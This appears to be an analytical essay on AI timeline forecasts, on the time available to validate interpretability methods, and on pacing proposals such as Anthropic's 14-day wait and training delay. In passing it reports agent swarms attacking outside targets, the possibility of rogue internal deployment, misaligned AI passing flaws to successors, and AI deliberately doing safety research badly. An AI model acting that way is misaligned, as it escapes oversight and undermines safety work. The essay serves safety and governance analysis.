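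In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. The months in the next table count from their November 2026 update.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | 3 |
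| Recent growth in research judgement continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 | 8 or 10 |
| Speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index keeps rising | July or December 2027 | 8 or 13 |
| Automation of tasks at Anthropic continues on trend | Late 2027 | about 12 |
| Self-reported speed-up of labour grows exponentially | Mid-2028 | about 19 |

The three-month figure is the least trustworthy. It comes from a model that had just failed, and only from the small minority of its simulations that happened to match the new measurement. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. But several of the slower methods may overestimate the time, because they leave out the extra acceleration that automation would cause. The group also ran a toy model by Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in about a year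 if software feedback can sustain itself.

### Reasons to expect longer

Epoch AI's Philip Trammell has argued that limits on parallel work could delay an explosion even after AI has fully automated research. In the growth equation, a low $\lambda$ can push $r$ below 1. In the table of doublings, the parallel penalty alone stretches ten doublings from 9 months to 23.

METR's *Notes* also include a slower forecast. A February 2026 model by Thomas Kwa, with only eight parameters, predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research in about 2032, nearly six years after the forecast. The model predates the assessment of Anthropic, so Kwa might now choose different parameters.

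Mowshowitz considers the danger very urgent but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Small differences in how fast an exponential trend accelerates can change the date substantially, and past measurements are noisy.

Epoch AI also tested the hardest part of research directly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-invented one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If people have to supply the best ideas for years, $R$ will not rise in step with $S$, and the feedback that drives the fast takeoff models will stay weak.

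### Why the measurements disagree

Measurements from 2026 suggest speed-ups ranging from 1.4 to 8 times or more. The range is wide partly because the measurements cover different stages of research. AI first increases the amount of code written, which makes researchers more productive. That speeds up software progress, which raises capabilities. The effect shrinks at most stages because each stage also depends on other inputs.

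Anthropic's June report, *When AI builds itself*, concerns the first stage. It says Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day as before, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) worked out what eight times the code implies for a researcher's total output. He found that if the code is as good as before, the speed-up is more than two under every standard economic model he tried, although others at METR disagreed. In one simple model of this kind, with coding weighted at one-third, the speed-up is $8^{1/3} = 2$.

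Surveys provide estimates for the second stage. METR (2026) compared two sets of self-reported speed-ups, about fourfold among Anthropic staff using Mythos Preview and about twofold in its own study. Both came with strong warnings. METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the safety research group Redwood Research said that a real fourfold speed-up was very unlikely, and that it would radically shorten its timelines if it believed the figure. A few months later, Cotra used METR's estimate that overall progress had doubled to derive an even higher figure. The survey results may have been less inflated than they looked, or Cotra's chain of assumptions may exaggerate the speed-up.

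Epoch's October test and METR's assessment are more compatible than their headlines suggest. Epoch asked models to find an important idea on their own. METR measured people and models working together, and also found that models could not yet make the most significant contributions alone. A model that can't invent a training method can still write the code, run the experiments and check the results for a person who has the idea. In one of Anthropic's recurring tests, models have to make training code run faster. The speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That task has a clear score, while an open-ended search for a new method doesn't have one until late in the work.

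Capability indices also measure different things. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suspects that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. He thinks coding matters more for a feedback loop. Acceleration can have causes other than automation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April, but attributed it to reasoning models, a new kind of model that people had developed.

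In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published pretraining results showing how well 13 of the company's base models predict a fixed sample of its own code, measured by log-perplexity, where lower is better (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. If capabilities sped up by the same factor, the 24-month gap would close in less than three and a half months.

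Capabilities probably don't follow pretraining loss that closely. Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that this loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Capabilities can therefore jump while loss barely changes, and perhaps the reverse. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use several output tokens, which could explain why the loss breaks its trend while capability indices do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis from a lightly reviewed note.

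The sudden fall may also have little to do with AI doing research. A commenter on the forum LessWrong (gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March as two years of research producing results at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human work and used computing power it already had. The steep part of the curve would then end when the backlog does. Two models trained after that would help test this explanation, but they could take most of a year to arrive.

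METR's estimate is the best single guide to the current pace because it includes unreleased models and measures capabilities directly. It supports a pace of about two, though there is a real chance that the pace is 1.4 or 3. It is much less useful for predicting whether the pace will keep rising. The best sign of that would be models starting to produce important research ideas without people, because the feedback in the growth equation cannot take full effect until they do.

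### From milestones to months

No forecaster has defined a milestone for interpretability research. The Automated Coder is the closest match if the work is mainly building tools and running experiments, as much of it is. But if a method fails because models represent goals in an unforeseen way, fixing it takes a new idea, and an agent that could supply one would be closer to the Superhuman AI Researcher. Agents already do useful work on tasks where success can be scored, as Anthropic's experiment on alignment failures showed in August 2026, so one could count the months from then.

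The end of the available time is harder to choose. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI would clearly be dangerously capable, but its arrival is probably too late a deadline, because a misaligned Superhuman AI Researcher could pass its flaws on to every later model before it matched top experts in other fields. It would do AI research inside the company, so the available time would end when the company first used it internally, even if its release were delayed. By a stricter standard, time may already have run out, because METR judged that the agents companies used internally in early 2026 could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment.

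The table combines these choices with the forecasts. Lifland and colleagues see an even chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI by around the end of 2027.

| Capable interpretability agents arrive | First dangerously capable AI | Available time |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, February 2027 | 6 months |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, September 2027 | 13 months |
| August 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI, end of 2027 | 16 months |
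| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, mid-2028 | about 22 months |
| August 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research, about 2032 | more than 5 years |
| With the Superhuman AI Researcher, September 2027 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI, end of 2027 | about 3 months |

For an August 2026 start, 11 to 22 months looks like a reasonable central range, based on the July 2027 and mid-2028 dates. Some people expect less time, including Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. Mowshowitz reports that in November Christiano predicted a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, which would be 9 to 15 months after August. The forecasts are not independent, because METR's assessment strongly influenced most of the recent ones. If later evidence lowers METR's estimate, many of them will change together.

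The last row assumes a different starting point, which changes the result substantially. If today's agents are good enough to begin validating methods, most of the central range is still ahead. If validation has to wait for agents with the judgement of a top researcher, only a few months remain, because those agents arrive at nearly the same time as the danger. Subtracting two separate forecasts is crude because it ignores how their errors are linked, but the growth equation leads to the same worry. Agents good enough to do all interpretability research could probably do most other AI research, and their arrival would start the feedback that shortens $T$.

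## Ways to gain time

If validation, acceptance and audits need more time than is left, people can either delay dangerously capable AI or do more of the safety work in advance. Many people at AI companies now support some kind of delay. Fist and Khan report in *Should we pace AI self-improvement* that more than 1,300 employees of US frontier companies signed an open letter in favour of building the tools to "pace" automated AI development, meaning to control its speed.

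### Amodei's two essays

People have proposed pausing AI since 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained that he thought a pause made little sense at the time because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way, so he compared studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By September 2026, he considered models an excellent source of evidence about what can go wrong. He believed that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

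Two developments had convinced Amodei. AI was speeding up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in companies, coordinating limits among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking global coordination.

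In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

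After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei wants a law that requires a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could increase substantially. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes both passages in full.

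As worded, the 14-day rule covers only capabilities research. A new model could start doing interpretability research on its first day, and staff could use it for other work.

### How much later dangerous AI would arrive

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect of each measure with the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI by three and a half to five months. This generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Postponing pretraining by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. Lifland thinks this last figure is a slight underestimate.

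Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to look further ahead in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

These delays are all much shorter than the year or two Amodei hoped for. Holding back a model slows research very little because researchers keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. If a company finishes a better model every two months and holds each one back for two months, its researchers are always one model behind, but they never stop working. The estimates are rough, since they depend on a forecasting model that had recently underestimated how soon AI would speed up research. Adding two months to the central range of 11 to 22 months from August 2026 would make it 13 to 24.

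### What fits into 14 days, six weeks or 90 days

The table compares the three periods with the measured delays and invented examples from earlier sections.

| Step | Time it takes | 14 days | Six weeks | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a new batch of test models | Days or weeks | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| One round of testing and redesign | One week to one month | Only a fast round | Yes | Yes, about three slow rounds |
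| Complete validation | 3.25 to 9 months | No | No | No, though the fastest version misses by only nine days |
| Light outside review of a finished safety argument | 29 to 83 days | No | Only the fastest | Yes |
| Set up outside evaluation at a company | 54 to 65 days | No | No | Yes |
| Acceptance by a company starting from nothing | About six months | No | No | No |
| Model evaluation of the EU code's standard length | 28 days | No | Yes | Yes, three in a row |

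Fourteen days include only ten business days, half the EU code's standard, but ten experts could still do a quick audit in that time if their tools were ready. The longer wait would differ less from past practice than it seems. miclchen infers that outside testers worked on snapshots of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. But newer models may need more time than older ones. annawang expects problems involving swarms, long tasks or memory to be harder to reveal in a short test, and so suggests lengthening the wait.

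Postponing pretraining leaves more time for validation and acceptance but not for the audit, which can't start until the model exists. A waiting period gives the audit more time by lengthening $w$ for the use it covers. In the invented example from the first section, training ends in month 13, first use is in month 14, and a two-month audit ends in month 15. With a 60-day wait, the model could not start work on its successor until month 15, when the audit ends. A 14-day wait would make no difference because it would end before month 14.

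### A fixed wait or a gate

A waiting period ends on a set date whatever the auditors have found, so it is not a deployment gate. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block models. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei described two ways to slow development further, which are to limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research or to block training or deployment until safeguards have caught up. He prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their models safer. Interpretability evidence would matter most under such a rule.

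Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against relying on safety cases to pace AI development for now. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to use their judgement under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies could continue dangerous development with official approval. This approach would also ignore the theft of a company's algorithms, and it might take effect only when very little time was left. As a stopgap, Westover suggests banning the use of any model in AI research until it is six months old, or sharply limiting the computing power for that research.

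Westover's main objection is persuasive when applied to evidence used to clear a model, which current interpretability methods cannot provide. It is weaker when applied to evidence used to block one, since investigators can follow up an alarm. A fixed wait could also be combined with a gate. During a six-month wait, auditors could complete the two-month audit in the example and still have four months to examine a repaired version.

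### Objections to slowing down

The commercial objection to delay is that competitors will catch up. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Two such delays would use up a three-month lead. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this "burning a lead" and notes that it gains only as much time as the lead allows. The Straits Times (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, sees the same pressure in Anthropic's choice of 14 days when Amodei recommends 60 to 90.

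A rule for the whole industry would remove much of this problem among US companies. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, also argues that competitors may have less reason to race than people assume. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your side builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other side does, and 10% if both hold back. If the other side races, you have a reason to race too. But if it holds back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so you are probably better off holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. But Carlsmith acknowledges that the argument fails if one side does not believe in the risk.

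China is outside the reach of US law. Westover thinks the US lead of several months leaves some room to slow down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that a domestic slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. This could justify a delay of months, but Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years and would probably require an international agreement.

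Companies may also spend the time on other things. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that staying at a dangerous level of capability without doing useful work could make things worse, because thieves would have longer to steal the model. Anthropic seems to be doing useful work. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues and is moving over 100 more technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. But a company could do all this without validating any interpretability methods, and validation may need some of the same people.

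Pacing would also be difficult to enforce. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that nobody yet knows what it would mean in practice. To enforce the 14-day rule, for example, someone would have to decide which research improves capabilities. An interpretability agent that discovers why a model reasons badly may also have found a way to improve its reasoning. Embedded evaluators could check such cases if they saw enough of the research. Computing power is easier to monitor, and Carlsmith considers it a promising basis for enforcement, though monitoring it reveals little about new algorithms.

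Other critics think the measures are far too small. Häggström assumes that six more generations of models would lead to a loss of control. Even if all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, the six waits would gain only 84 days. He also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the best practice that Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate". But Lifland thinks the 14-day wait is worth having, partly as practice. Amodei has said the wait may get longer.

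Longer delays would postpone the benefits of AI, and Carlsmith estimates when they would still be worth it. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe that does not involve AI. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both, another year of delay would be worth it if it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks delay could easily achieve this for at least the first few years. The reduction depends on people doing the research, so he wants any slowdown to allow alignment work on real AI systems, including work by AI agents.

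### Preparing before the agents arrive

The required time starts when capable interpretability agents arrive, so any work people finish before then shortens it. They can do this work without an agreement between competitors.

**Building test models and benchmarks early** removes most of $c$, the time at the start of validation. Spare batches also shorten each later round. *AuditBench*, which has 56 flawed models, shows that a research team can already build such a collection. But teams would have to keep their collections private so that agents can't learn the answers, and they can't build tests in advance for kinds of failure they haven't foreseen.

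Agreeing on **acceptance thresholds** in advance shortens $A$. Fist and Khan suggest that concrete thresholds could also help people who disagree about the risk to compromise, since those who expect no danger would expect the thresholds never to be reached. Anthropic already has written thresholds, though METR disagreed with it over one of them. Proposals for government rules are less complete. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that the parts of OpenAI's proposed framework that would override state laws are much more detailed than its thresholds and measurement methods. A threshold set too early may turn out to be wrong. Decision-makers could reduce this risk by first agreeing on acceptable error rates and then, after validation, choosing the probe score that achieves them.

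**Trained reviewers** shorten both $A$ and $a$, because they can follow a method while researchers are still testing it and then audit the first model without delay. METR's staff at Anthropic are an early example, though few of the people who could do this work are interpretability specialists. Public agencies have even less capacity. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls the $15 million budget of the US government's AI testing centre too small for reliable, systematic assessments. Auditing games could both train reviewers and measure their skill, but some of the skills they learn may be out of date by the time a better method arrives.

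**Reserving computing power** shortens $V$ where a team would otherwise wait for chips, especially in the trial on a frontier model. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a company that divides its chips between capability research, safety research and customers. Moving chips from customers to safety research early lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk started lower, without changing when new capabilities arrived. Committing the chips before anyone knew which safety methods would work had little downside, unless the safety work also advanced capabilities. These results come from a calibrated economic model, not from any company's experience. A reserve also can't make a single training run finish sooner, and executives may be tempted to take it back when a competitor pulls ahead.

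**Narrower claims** shorten $V$ and probably $A$, because a team needs far fewer test models to support a modest catch rate than a high one. Anthropic already uses interpretability to support modest claims. But a narrow claim cannot justify a broad decision. If a probe catches only one kind of hidden goal, decision-makers need separate evidence about every other kind.

Together these preparations could save more time than the proposed waits would add. The first section's invented example needed 17 months when only 14 were available. Suppose that ready-made test models and reserved chips each take a month off its nine months of validation, and that trained reviewers with agreed thresholds cut acceptance from six months to two. With the two-month audit, the total is then

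$$7 + 2 + 2 = 11 \text{ months},$$

which leaves three months to spare. Adding two months to the available time, about what Lifland expects from the proposed legal wait, would bring it only to 16. The savings are guesses, however, and the two-month audit would still not fit if the company finished training only a month before first use.

### Carlsmith on where to spend the time

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith considers when a delay would be most useful. He describes two feedback loops. In one, AI does research that makes AI more capable, which improves the research. In the other, safe AI does work that lets people use more capable AI safely. If only the first loop benefits from AI labour, he expects people to lose control quickly unless they greatly restrain development. The second loop therefore has to outpace the first or help people restrain it.

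Carlsmith calls the best period for slowing down the "sweet spot", when AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. If only a limited delay is possible, he suggests delaying then, because AI can do much more with each month. This resembles Amodei's reason for rejecting a pause in 2023. For interpretability, it would mean slowing down once agents can run validation experiments well but before a company lets them build their successors unsupervised.

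He adds three caveats. Early restraint might make later restraint easier, because governments and companies would have practised it and built the necessary institutions. People who promise to slow down at the last moment may fail to do so. And nobody knows exactly when the sweet spot begins or ends.

There may be no sweet spot, if AI becomes dangerous as soon as it becomes useful enough. It could also pass too quickly to matter, or people might fail to get good safety work out of the models. Carlsmith's more basic worries are that people could not evaluate the work, that AI systems might deliberately do safety research badly, and that using AI systems for this research might give them dangerous opportunities. As he understands their view, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think AI labour will not help enough until people have made radical progress on alignment, probably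 after enhancing human abilities during a long global pause.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay extended the worry about evaluation to interpretability, commenting that AI systems may well produce a theory of how another model's mind works, but that people might not be able to tell if it was subtly wrong. The commenter was somewhat reassured because it should be hard to construct a small theory that makes many correct predictions and still contains a hidden, dangerous error. Agents could test thousands of those predictions during a delay. People can rely on the results only if the test models include flaws that the agents did not know about, so people, or AI systems they already trust, have to do some of the preparation before the sweet spot begins.
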